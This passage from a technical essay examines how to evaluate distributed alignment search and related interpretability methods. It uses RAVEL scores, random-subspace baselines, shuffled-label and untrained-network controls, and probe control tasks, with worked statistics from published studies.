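Suppose the method identifies part of the model's state as encoding "continent", and we replace that part for Paris with the same part for Tokyo. If the prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", the model should answer "Asia". The *Cause* score is the share of such prompts on which the answer changes to the source's value. If the prompt is "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French". The *Isolate* score is the share of such prompts on which the answer stays the same, averaged over the other attributes. The benchmark's main score, *Disentangle*, is the plain average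 of the two.

RAVEL's Isolate prompts are label-preserving pairs, but they are more demanding than many of those in hierarchical equality. When two hierarchical equality inputs have the same first relation, the correct swap may replace values with identical ones. In RAVEL, the swap changes the continent from Europe to Asia, and the model must still give the right language.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B. They compared ordinary DAS with a version called multi-task DAS, which also trains on prompts about the other attributes. The table gives their results on entities that the methods had not seen in training, and adds a null intervention on a perfect model for comparison. (The null row assumes that the base and the source always differ in the target attribute.)

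| Entities | Method | Cause | Isolate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | DAS | 73.0% | 51.3% | 62.1% |
| Cities | Multi-task DAS | 57.1% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
| Verbs | DAS | 52.3% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| Verbs | Multi-task DAS | 8.8% | 90.2% | 49.5% |
| Any | Do nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% |

For cities, ordinary DAS changed the target attribute more often than multi-task DAS did, but it also altered the other attributes about half the time. Multi-task DAS altered them much less often.

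For verbs, the two averages are only 2.3 points apart, but the interventions behave very differently. Multi-task DAS rarely changed the attribute it was meant to change. On the past tense, it succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 92.0% for ordinary DAS. Multi-task DAS's overall average of 49.5% is slightly below the 50% that doing nothing would score on a model that answered every prompt correctly. Llama2-7B answered 95.1% of the verb prompts correctly, so doing nothing would score about 48% on it.

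So averaging the two scores brings back the problem that separating them solved. In the benchmark's overall results on unseen entities, four of the eight methods scored below 50%. A reader who saw only those averages might think these methods had found something, even though an intervention that changed nothing could score about as well.

A low Isolate score also needs careful interpretation, because whether a label should be preserved depends on the high-level model. RAVEL treats the attributes as separate variables, but a city's country determines its continent and usually its language. If the model computes the language from the country, then swapping the country should change the language too. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tested, and they acknowledge that perfect scores on both measures may be impossible.

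### Fewer pairs and different inputs

Filtering by label reduces the sample by a factor of q. With 1,000 pairs and q = 0.25, about 250 remain. If the measured accuracy is 60%, its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 250) = 3.1 percentage points

compared with 1.5 points for 1,000 pairs. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 66%. In the version of hierarchical equality with twenty objects, where q is 0.095, only 95 pairs would remain and the standard error would be 5 points.

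Filtering adds little work when a program generates the inputs, because the experimenter can draw about 4,000 pairs, compute their labels with the algorithm, and run the network only on the 1,000 or so that qualify. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share an input are not. With 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, each input appears in 1,999 pairs, and one unusual input can affect all of them. Resampling inputs rather than pairs gives a more accurate margin of error.

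The correctness filter is harder to compensate for, because it depends on what the network can do. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, measured how many internal features they had to edit to switch a model's answer from one option to another. They kept only pairs on which the model answered the base prompt correctly. This typically retained 90–98% of pairs on two of their tasks. On a third, where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt, it retained 57–77%, leaving 17 to 23 valid pairs per run. With 20 pairs, a success rate of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

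Filtering also changes which inputs the score describes. In the conjunction, every label-changing pair has a base whose second boolean is True, so keeping only these pairs removes half of the possible base inputs. A correctness filter removes the inputs that the network finds difficult, and the network may use a different method on those inputs. Huang and colleagues openly accept this limit. They want to explain why models succeed, so they selected the entities and prompt templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that their benchmark could be extended to explain failures.

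Filtering also makes models harder to compare. On the addition problems in *MIB*, Llama-3.1 8B is right 96% of the time and Gemma-2 2B is right 65% of the time. If each model is equally accurate on base and source, and its mistakes on the two are independent, then requiring both answers to be correct keeps 92% of pairs for Llama and 42% for Gemma. The two scores would then come from different sets of problems, and Gemma's set would contain fewer hard ones.

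*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of how vision-language models judge whether content is safe, has the same difficulty. In its intervention tests, eligible pairs are selected separately for each model, and one requirement is that the model correctly tells the safe version from the unsafe one. Its direct comparisons between models instead use the same 57 text pairs and 60 image pairs for every model, including inputs that a model misclassified. Another solution is to score every model only on the pairs that all of them answer correctly, but this makes the sample even smaller.

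### Filtering the training pairs as well

DAS learns its subspace from pairs, so the experimenter also has to choose which pairs to train on. If the network is accurate and confident, a label-preserving pair does little to guide the search towards the variable, because a swap that has no effect already gives the right label with high probability. But the loss on such a pair does penalise a subspace that changes the answer when it shouldn't. Training only on label-changing pairs removes this penalty, and on a task with two answers it rewards any subspace whose swap flips the output.

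In the RAVEL experiments, ordinary DAS trained only on prompts about the target attribute, where the answer should change, and its subspaces for cities disturbed the other attributes about half the time. Adding prompts where the answer should stay the same raised the Isolate score from 51.3% to 89.8%. On verbs, the same addition produced an intervention that was close to null. Huang and colleagues chose the size of each subspace by its average score on development data, on which a null intervention scores nearly 50%. Requiring a minimum Cause score would have guarded against selecting a near-null intervention.

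The correctness filter appears to matter less in training. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) presents a method that, like DAS, learns a rotation of the network's state. Removing the correctness filter from its training on Gemma-2 2B lowered IIA from 90.24% to 89.34%. Shuffling which source went with which base lowered IIA by at most 1.34 points. Neither comparison varied the share of label-preserving pairs, so we can't use them to decide how many to include.

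Filtering both training and test pairs by label is the riskiest combination, because no remaining pair would reveal a learned subspace that transfers too much. Keeping label-preserving pairs in the test set and scoring them separately avoids this problem, even when training uses only label-changing pairs, but it does not fully establish what the subspace contains. On Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, for example, copying the whole state could still score well after all label-preserving pairs were removed.

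## What does a random subspace score, and what does that show?

Scoring the two kinds of pair separately shows where an intervention succeeds, but not whether any subspace of the same size would have done as well. To test this, the experimenter can replace the trained rotation with a random one and measure IIA again without training, keeping the location, the test pairs and the number of swapped dimensions the same. The result is the *random-subspace baseline*.

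Let k be the number of swapped dimensions, as before, and let D now be the number of dimensions in the whole state. To draw a random subspace, one can fill a D-by-k matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution, then adjust the columns so that they have length one and are at right angles to each other. This makes every k-dimensional subspace equally likely. Scores vary between draws, so the experimenter should repeat the procedure several times and report the average and the spread.

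### How much a random subspace carries over

We can work out roughly what to expect before running anything. Let z be the log odds of the counterfactual label over the network's original answer, on a pair where the two differ. Write Δ for h(s) − h(b), and w for the gradient of z, which records how much z responds to a small change in each dimension of the state. If the rest of the network is roughly linear, then

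effect of swapping a subspace = wᵀ P Pᵀ Δ

effect of copying the whole state = wᵀ Δ

Now average over random subspaces. They have no preferred direction, so the average of P Pᵀ must be a multiple of the identity matrix, cI. The diagonal entries of P Pᵀ always sum to k, and those of cI sum to cD, so c = k/D. Therefore

average effect of a random swap = (k/D) × effect of copying the whole state

A theorem from Tanyel and Ayvaz makes this intuitive by showing that, to the same approximation, the effects of swapping D orthogonal directions add up to the effect of copying the whole state. If nothing distinguishes the directions, each contributes 1/D of the total on average.

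The same ratio appears in *SYN-DIGITS* (2026), a study of simulated "digital twins" of real people. It proves that the expected overlap between a fixed subspace and a random one of the same size is their size divided by the number of dimensions in the full space. For single directions in a space of 123 dimensions, the average overlap was 0.008, but the middle 90% of draws ranged from 0 to 0.030, so a single draw can give an overlap several times the average.

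For a swap on one pair, a similar calculation gives the standard deviation between draws. As a share of the whole-state effect, it is about

√( k (D − k) (1 + cos² θ) / D³ ) / cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Δ. The table uses 80°, one of the angles in Tanyel and Ayvaz's worked examples.

| Dimensions swapped (k) | Dimensions in the state (D) | Average share of the whole-state effect | Standard deviation of one draw |
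|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.024% | 0.14 points |
| 256 | 4,096 | 6.25% | 2.2 points |
| 256 | 768 | 33.3% | 9.9 points |

Swapping one random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space has almost no effect, and it is almost as likely to push the answer the wrong way as the right way. But swapping a random 256 dimensions out of 768, a size that Geiger and colleagues used in BERT, transfers a third of the effect on average without any training.

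IIA counts only the network's top answer, so it can miss these effects. Suppose the network favours its original answer by 4 units of log odds, and copying the whole state would make it favour the other answer by 4, a shift of 8 units. A random 256-dimensional subspace shifts the log odds by 0.5 on average if the state has 4,096 dimensions, and by 2.7 if it has 768. Neither shift reaches the 4 units needed to change the answer. In this example, a random subspace typically scores the same as a null intervention until it covers half the state, and the same as a whole-state copy after that. On pairs where the network favours its original answer by less, a smaller subspace would be enough to change the answer.

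### Measured effects of random directions

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares random directions with whole-state copies on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, a language model must continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Every pair is label-changing, and the counterfactual label is the source's answer. The score is the change in log odds, so it also registers shifts too small to change the top answer.

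| Model | D | Expected share, 1/D | Random direction | Whole-state copy | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14m | 128 | 0.8% | 0.03 | 1.40 | 2.1% |
| Pythia-31m | 256 | 0.4% | 0.02 | 2.44 | 0.8% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,048 | 0.05% | 0.02 | 4.11 | 0.5% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 4,096 | 0.02% | 0.01 | 4.20 | 0.2% |

The measured shares are small and fall as the state gets wider, as expected, but they are all above 1/D. The scoring probably explains much of the excess. At each layer, Arora and colleagues took the best result over the regions of the sentence, which favours scores that are high by chance. Rounding to two decimals also matters when the score is 0.01.

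They also tried the first principal component, the single direction along which the states vary most. Finding it requires no information about the network's output. In Pythia-6.9b it scored 1.81, or 43% of the whole-state effect, compared with 0.2% for a random direction. So a one-dimensional swap can score 181 times as high as the random baseline just by using the direction in which the states differ most. The random baseline controls for the number of dimensions but not for how much of the variation they contain.

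*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) therefore uses both controls, swapping a random subspace in one and the top eight principal components in the other. It copies states between a language model's original version and a version after reinforcement learning, and measures accuracy on competition mathematics. Copying an eight-dimensional subspace linked to "thinking" from the original into the trained version closed 75% of the accuracy gap between them. Copying a random eight-dimensional subspace gave −3%, meaning accuracy moved slightly the wrong way. In the other direction, a random subspace closed 10% of the gap, or 2.2 percentage points.

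When the swapped subspace is large, the random baseline no longer approximates a null intervention. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) swaps half of the state's dimensions in every experiment, after an initial search in which the number of dimensions had little effect. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), one learned subspace took up 14.88% of the original dimensions and another 46.87%. A random subspace with around half of the state's dimensions carries over about half of the effect of swapping the whole state, and its IIA could be anywhere between the null score and the score of a whole-state copy. In that case, the experimenter should also report the null score.

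### Alpaca and the price tags

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) describe this baseline in unusual detail in *Interpretability at Scale*. They studied Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions in each state. Each prompt gives a lower and an upper price limit, then an amount. The model must answer Yes if the amount is between the limits and No otherwise. All the numbers lie between 0.00 and 9.99, and the limits are 2.50 to 7.50 apart. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly.

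The researchers considered four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly:

- **Left Boundary** has one true-or-false variable, whether the amount is above the lower limit. The final step also checks the upper limit.
- **Left and Right Boundary** has two such variables, one for each limit, and answers Yes if both are true.
- **Mid-point Distance** stores the mid-point between the limits. It answers Yes if the amount is no further from the mid-point than half the distance between the limits.
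- **Bracket Identity** stores the two limits together as one variable.

For Left Boundary, suppose the base has limits of 2.50 and 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, while the source has limits of 3.50 and 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. Both answers are No, because the base's amount is too low and the source's is too high. But the source's amount is above its lower limit, so its Left Boundary value is true. If we copy that value into the base, the algorithm outputs Yes, because 1.50 is below the base's upper limit.

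To search for these variables, Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. It places a movable boundary among the rotated coordinates and swaps those inside it. During training the boundary is soft, so coordinates near it blend base and source values. During testing, each coordinate is either swapped or left alone. The researchers ran the search at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and at many token positions, with 20,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and kept the best of three random seeds.

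For the baseline, Wu and colleagues kept the learned widths and made the rotation random. IIA was about 0.50 for the two boundary algorithms and about 0.60 for the other two. They attribute the difference to how often the intervention flips the original label, which is q, the share of label-changing pairs.

Their explanation fits the k/D rule. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the state, so a random rotation of that width should be nearly null. If it is, and if Alpaca's mistakes are spread evenly over the pairs, we can reverse the earlier formula for a network that errs:

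q = (0.85 − floor) / (2 × 0.85 − 1)

A floor of 0.50 gives q = 50%, and a floor of 0.60 gives q = 36%.

These floors depend on the test pairs as well as the algorithm. If the limits and amounts were drawn uniformly, apart from the restriction on the gap, and base and source were drawn independently, 38% of pairs would be label-changing for Bracket Identity, close to the 36% above, but only 32% would be for Left Boundary. Left Boundary's floor of 0.50 suggests that the researchers sampled label-changing and label-preserving pairs more evenly for that algorithm.

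With trained rotations, the highest scores were 0.90 for Left Boundary, 0.86 for Left and Right Boundary, 0.70 for Mid-point Distance and 0.72 for Bracket Identity. Wu and colleagues accepted the first two algorithms and rejected the others. The Bracket Identity score is only 0.12 above its floor, compared with 0.40 for Left Boundary, so the raw 0.72 could be mistaken for partial success.

Each peak is the maximum over dozens of locations, so some may be high by luck. Comparing scores at a single location avoids this problem. At layer 10 and token position 75, the score for Left and Right Boundary was 0.83 with the trained rotation and 0.53 with a random one. The two rejected algorithms scored about 0.60 there with random rotations.

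### Rescaling between a floor and a ceiling

Because the floors differ, raw scores for different algorithms are not directly comparable. One remedy is to rescale each score:

rescaled score = (IIA − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Rescaling sets the floor to 0% and the ceiling to 100%. Wu and colleagues used Alpaca's task accuracy, 0.85, as the ceiling because they reasoned that a network that often fails the task will also fail many interventions.

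With the random-rotation floors, Left Boundary scores (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50) = 114%, and Bracket Identity scores (0.72 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 48%. Left Boundary's score is above 100%, so task accuracy isn't a strict upper limit. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap can occasionally put the model in a better state than its own run did.

Another possible baseline is the score from always giving the most frequent label, reported as 66%. The last column of the table uses this figure for all four algorithms, although the true value may differ between their test sets.

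| Algorithm | Random-rotation floor | Peak IIA | Rescaled with that floor | Rescaled with a floor of 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.50 | 0.90 | 114% | 126% |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.50 | 0.86 | 103% | 105% |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.60 | 0.70 | 40% | 21% |
| Bracket Identity | 0.60 | 0.72 | 48% | 32% |

The ranking is the same with either floor, but the rejected algorithms lose a third to a half of their rescaled scores when the floor is 0.66. A random rotation approximates an intervention that does little, while the frequency of the most common label is the score an intervention would get if it pushed the network towards that label regardless of the source. Training could easily produce the second kind of intervention, so a trained subspace should score above both floors.

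The caption to the paper's main heatmaps defines the lower end of the colour scale first as the most frequent label and then as the random rotation. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), the project's web page, mentions only a "dummy classifier". The choice of floor affects how we read the heatmaps because it determines which score appears as zero. Wu and colleagues point out that the accepted algorithms score close to zero at most positions, while the rejected ones score above zero everywhere. But if we applied a floor of 0.50 to Bracket Identity, an intervention that did nothing would score 0.60 and appear as 29%.

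Rescaling also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 test examples, an IIA of 0.72 has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. After rescaling, the standard error is 5.7 points with a floor of 0.60 and 7.5 points with a floor of 0.66, even if we treat the floor and ceiling as exact.

*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) uses neither of these two floors. It uses the null score, measured without any intervention, because changing the hidden variable sometimes leaves the prediction unchanged. With a ceiling of 1, the rescaled score on an accurate network is the lowest possible accuracy on label-changing pairs, as derived earlier. The score has no such concrete meaning when the ceiling is task accuracy. If we treat the random-rotation floors as null scores and use a ceiling of 1, Alpaca's peaks become 80% for Left Boundary and 30% for Bracket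 Identity, but these are only rough guides to label-changing accuracy because Alpaca makes mistakes.

### When the learned width shrinks to zero

In some runs of Boundless DAS, the boundary moves until no coordinates are left inside it. With k = 0, the altered state h′ equals h(b), so the intervention changes nothing and its IIA is the null score. For Bracket Identity, this score should be close to the floor of 0.60.

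Wu and colleagues sampled 100 runs and counted a run as a failure if its width shrank to zero, meaning the search had found no significant causal role for the state. The width may shrink because, when a location contains nothing useful, a swap can only disturb the label-preserving pairs, so the loss is lowest when nothing is swapped. A random rotation of width zero also swaps nothing, so comparison with the baseline correctly shows no difference.

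But a learned subspace can have a width above zero and still fail. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the subspaces that Boundless DAS learned for the carry covered about half of the state, but swapping them produced the exact counterfactual answer only 3.1% and 9.4% of the time, even on the problems used to choose between seeds. The widths may have stayed this large because every pair in that study was label-changing, so there was nothing to gain from swapping less.

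### Why beating a random subspace is not enough

For Alpaca, the random rotations show that label statistics alone cannot account for a score of 0.90. They don't show how high a trained rotation could score in a network that lacks the variable, because training searches for a subspace that scores much better than a typical random one. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation with 16.8 million entries, all adjusted to produce the counterfactual labels.

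Even a single direction can have a far larger effect when it is chosen well than when it is chosen at random. In the 80° example with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average 0.024% of the effect of copying the whole state, while the best direction has 338% by Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula. No practical number of random draws would come near the best direction, but gradient descent can move towards it.

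A learned subspace can score higher than every random subspace without containing the hypothesised variable. Wu and colleagues' search reached an IIA of up to 69% even in a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Measuring how much of a score comes from the search requires a control subspace that is also learned.

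## What do shuffled variables and untrained networks control for?

The experimenter can learn the control subspace too, by rerunning the search where there is no correct subspace to find. The *shuffled-variable control* scrambles the variable or the labels while keeping the same network. An untrained-network control runs the search with the original labels on a network whose weights are still random.

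The control needs the same locations, subspace size, training pairs and number of restarts as the real search. Restarts matter because researchers often report the best of several runs. In *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, three runs that differed only in their random seed scored 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952. Comparing the best of three real runs with a single control run would exaggerate the difference.

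### Control tasks for probes

The idea of a trained control comes from work on probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a value from a network's state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could score well because the states encode parts of speech, or because the probe itself had learned which words are usually nouns.

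To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Nothing in ELMo's training depended on these tags, so a probe could only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They call this a *control task*, and define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

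| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer learns arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

The control depends on giving each word one random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe that memorises these tags in training can use them on new sentences, so its accuracy there can show how much it is able to memorise. If every occurrence had its own random tag, memorising the training sentences would not help on new ones, and both weak and powerful probes would score at chance on held-out text.

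*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, leaves out this condition and describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences. On one task, its control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while its real probes scored at least 99.97%. This is a good check that no information has leaked from the training data into the test data, but it doesn't measure capacity, because a probe with far more capacity would also have scored about 50%.

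*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning. One control assigns each position a random label shared by all its states, so a probe can learn the labels by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can learn only the position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat the second control, so they had learned more than position.

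Selectivity also has a weakness, because it attributes success on the control to the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random word tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the paper, although another experiment pointed the other way. The network's state can also help with the control, because random tags are easier to learn when the state makes each word easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang found signs of this in ELMo. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first but more selective (31.4 compared with 26.0). They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

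### Shuffled labels in BERT

*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a 2026 blog post, applies trained controls to an experiment from the original DAS paper. That experiment uses the entailment task and algorithm from the 2020 study by Geiger, Richardson and Potts. The algorithm has one true-or-false variable for the relation between the two words and another for negation. The DAS paper reported an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9, using a subspace of 256 of the 768 dimensions. The blog post's replication reached 0.952.

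The post's author then ran the search on the same trained network with two scrambled targets. One kept the base–source pairs but shuffled their counterfactual labels. The other gave each example two random true-or-false values and computed the labels from those. The search scored about 0.50 on both, and the author concluded that the rotation isn't powerful enough to fit arbitrary targets.

The held-out scores can't support that conclusion. If a test label is True half the time, independently of the inputs, then for any patched answer n and label c

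P[ n = c ] = P[ n = True ] × ½ + P[ n = False ] × ½ = ½

This holds however powerful the search is. A method that had memorised every training label would also score about 0.50. (The random-variable control could be an exception if its test pairs reused training examples with the same random values, because memorised values would then carry over.)

The training loss is more informative, because a search that could memorise arbitrary labels would fit its own training pairs. The rotation has 589,824 entries and there were only 24,000 training pairs, so memorisation isn't obviously impossible. The post gives the losses as totals without defining them. The training pairs make 375 batches of 64, and the search went through them five times, so the average loss per pair depends on whether the totals cover one pass or all five:

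| Target | Held-out IIA | Total loss | Average if one pass | Average if five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct algorithm | 0.952 | 77.4 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.507 | 679.7 | 1.81 | 0.36 |
| Random variables | 0.503 | 2,372.5 | 6.33 | 1.27 |

An intervention that gave both answers equal probability would have an average loss of 0.69. If the totals cover one pass, both controls did worse than this even on their training pairs, which supports the post's conclusion. If they cover all five passes, the search had partly memorised the shuffled labels. The post describes the losses as dropping and then levelling off, which fits one-pass totals better.

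Even so, DAS could fail to fit labels that have no pattern and still fit a wrong variable that has one. Hewitt and Liang's method suggests a harder control. The three-object version of hierarchical equality has nine ordered pairs of objects. The experimenter could give each pair a fixed random value, True or False, and use that value in place of "first pair equal". The same nine pairs would appear in the test set, so DAS could score above chance if it can fit an arbitrary variable. The experimenter should draw several assignments, because any one might resemble real equality by accident.

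### Arbitrary output words

In *CausalGym*, Arora and colleagues use a control that DAS can learn. They keep the inputs and the two classes but replace the answer words. For example, on a task where the model should continue with "he" or "she", the swap must instead produce "dog" or "give". They took these two words from Wu and colleagues, and explain that they could not copy Hewitt and Liang's control exactly because the labels in their tasks already depend on the words in the input.

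The language model would not normally continue these sentences with "dog" or "give", so a large effect on the control must come from the search. Arora and colleagues define selectivity as the effect on the real words minus the effect on the arbitrary ones, both measured in log odds.

| Model | DAS effect | DAS selectivity | Probe effect | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14m | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
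| Pythia-160m | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 9.58 | 2.99 | 3.48 | 4.08 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

In the largest model, DAS has almost three times the effect of a linear probe's direction, but lower selectivity. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of its advantage comes from having access to the model's outputs during training. A probe lacks that access. Renaming its two classes shouldn't change the direction it learns, so the control barely penalises it. (Its selectivity can exceed its effect if that direction moves the arbitrary words slightly the wrong way.)

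The linear approximation from the previous section explains how DAS can do this. For a single direction a of length one,

effect of the swap = (w · a) × (a · Δ)

Here w is the gradient for "dog" over "give", and Δ is still the difference between the two states. The first factor measures how strongly a movement along a affects the choice between the two words, and the second measures how much the two states differ along a. If w and Δ are at right angles, copying the whole state has no effect on that choice. But copying only the component along the direction halfway between w and Δ has an effect equal to half the product of their lengths. DAS can therefore connect information in the state to an output that the network never connected it to.

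A large effect on the control shows that the search could have produced much of the real effect without using a direction the network already had, but it doesn't prove that the real result is spurious. DAS might find the network's own direction for "he" and "she", and construct an artificial one only when the task requires "dog" and "give". The control also doesn't test the choice of variable, because the two classes stay the same.

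### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network cannot contain a variable learned through training. The BERT replication ran DAS on a version of the model with random weights and got scores of 0.360, 0.385 and 0.393 with subspace sizes of 64, 128 and 256. The replication describes these scores as well below chance.

A score of 0.36 would be very strange if IIA here means plain accuracy, because an intervention that always gave the same answer would score about 0.50 on balanced labels. With the 1,920 test pairs that Geiger and colleagues used, 0.36 would be 12 standard errors below that, so the search would have to find interventions that are consistently wrong more often than chance.

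A likelier explanation is that the scores are macro-F1, a measure that averages performance over the two possible answers. For each answer, F1 combines precision (how often the network is right when it gives that answer) with recall (how many of the cases with that label it gets):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a network always answers True on balanced data, its precision for True is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for True is 0.667. Its F1 for False is 0. The average F1 is 0.333, although the accuracy is 50%.

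The post labels its task scores as F1 and gives exactly 0.333 for the networks with randomised upper layers. If its IIA is also an F1 score, the untrained networks were at chance, not below it. A network that gave one answer 92% of the time, regardless of the correct label, would have a macro-F1 of 0.393. The low scores quoted earlier for this experiment would then result from the measure and would not show that a trained search can do worse than guessing. The measure would also explain why the shuffled-label control scored 0.507, because the trained BERT still gives both answers, and random guesses split evenly between two answers have a macro-F1 of about 0.50.

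The post also reports a gradual version of this test, in which the author randomised the trained BERT from the output downwards:

| Randomised parts | Task score | IIA at layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Output classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Also layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Also layer 10 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Also layer 9 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Also layer 8 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Also layer 7 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
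| Everything | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The author counts this as a pass, because IIA falls as the learned weights disappear. But in the row where layers 10 and 11 are random, trained swaps still reach an IIA of 0.699, even though the network's task score is what it would get by giving the same answer to every input. Since the network doesn't solve the task, this IIA can't describe how it does so.

The state at layer 9 is still intact in that network, so it still contains information about negation and word relations. The later layers have never learned to use this information. The search probably found a subspace whose swaps happen to push the random layers towards the wanted answer, as DAS does with "dog" and "give". (This assumes that the author reran the search after each step. The original rotation would mostly produce states like those of ordinary inputs, and this network answers all of those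 the same way.)

#### Wider networks give the search more to work with

In the original DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues used untrained networks as a control on the hierarchical equality task. These random networks took 16 input numbers and were right 50% of the time. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA increased when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input. The replication gives an IIA of 0.64 for hidden layers 256 times the size of the input.

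Geiger and colleagues had expected this, because more neurons provide more random structure to search through. The trained networks in their main experiment had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer. Random networks of about that size stayed near chance, so the trained networks' near-perfect scores can't come from the search alone. This control does not carry over to their BERT experiment, which used a much wider state and a different task.

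The random LLaMA model in which Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of 69% was much larger, with 7 billion weights. It failed the price-tag task because it hardly ever answered Yes or No, so a null intervention would also score close to 0%. With Boundless DAS, scores ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token position.

With 1,000 test examples, 69% is only two standard errors above the 66% from always giving the most frequent label, and it is the highest accuracy among many positions. Wu and colleagues explain that the search had found a way to make the network answer Yes or No, but not to choose correctly between them. They could also make it answer "dog" or "give".

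Wu and colleagues then tested whether the subspace learned in the random model still worked under new conditions. Its IIA fell to 0 on all their robustness checks and in a LLaMA model with different random weights. In Alpaca, a subspace trained with one pair of price limits scored 0.94 on those limits and 0.95 on a new pair. Transfer therefore separated Alpaca from the random model much more clearly than the original test pairs did. However, they searched only the first layer of the random model but seven layers of Alpaca, so they had fewer chances to find a high score in the control.

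#### More flexible maps

DAS is limited to rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted functions can map any network onto any algorithm, provided the network solves the task. They also ran experiments with increasingly flexible maps, including on networks that could not solve the task.

They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can transform the state nonlinearly as well as rotate it. On hierarchical equality, their most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in an untrained network with 16 neurons per layer.

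They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's intermediate variable records which of the two names is repeated. Untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, reached an IIA of 100% with non-linear maps.

The largest of these models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training, so its score did not reflect whether the model had learned anything. The IIA of linear maps broadly followed the model's accuracy, and came close to 100% only once the model had finished training. This supports restricting the search to rotations, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify the preference. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes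 exceeded the model's accuracy.

The non-linear maps' IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different names. A flexible map may be learning what to do with each name, much as a probe memorises a random tag for each word. Ordinary held-out pairs can fail to reveal this memorisation because they reuse the same names.

### Why a plausible wrong variable is harder to rule out

Each control replaces a different part of the experiment, so each rules out a different explanation for a high score:

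| Control | What the experimenter replaces | What a score at the floor rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between pairs and labels | Information leaking from training pairs to test pairs |
| Fixed random values for words or objects | The variable | A search that can exploit any variable it can memorise |
| Arbitrary output words | The words that express the answer | A search that can steer the network to any output |
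| Randomised upper layers | The way the network uses the state | A search that connects stored information to the output by itself |
| Untrained network | Everything the network has learned | A score that comes only from the search and the architecture |

All of these controls can score at the floor even when the network has learned a variable that only resembles the hypothesised one. The replication acknowledges that it tested only "obviously wrong" algorithms and suggests testing plausible ones next.

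For example, suppose a network solves hierarchical equality by computing whether the first two objects are identical, but a researcher wrongly believes that it checks whether they have the same colour. Identical objects always share a colour. If the two objects are identical in half the inputs and share a colour in 20% of the rest, the two variables have the same value on 90% of inputs.

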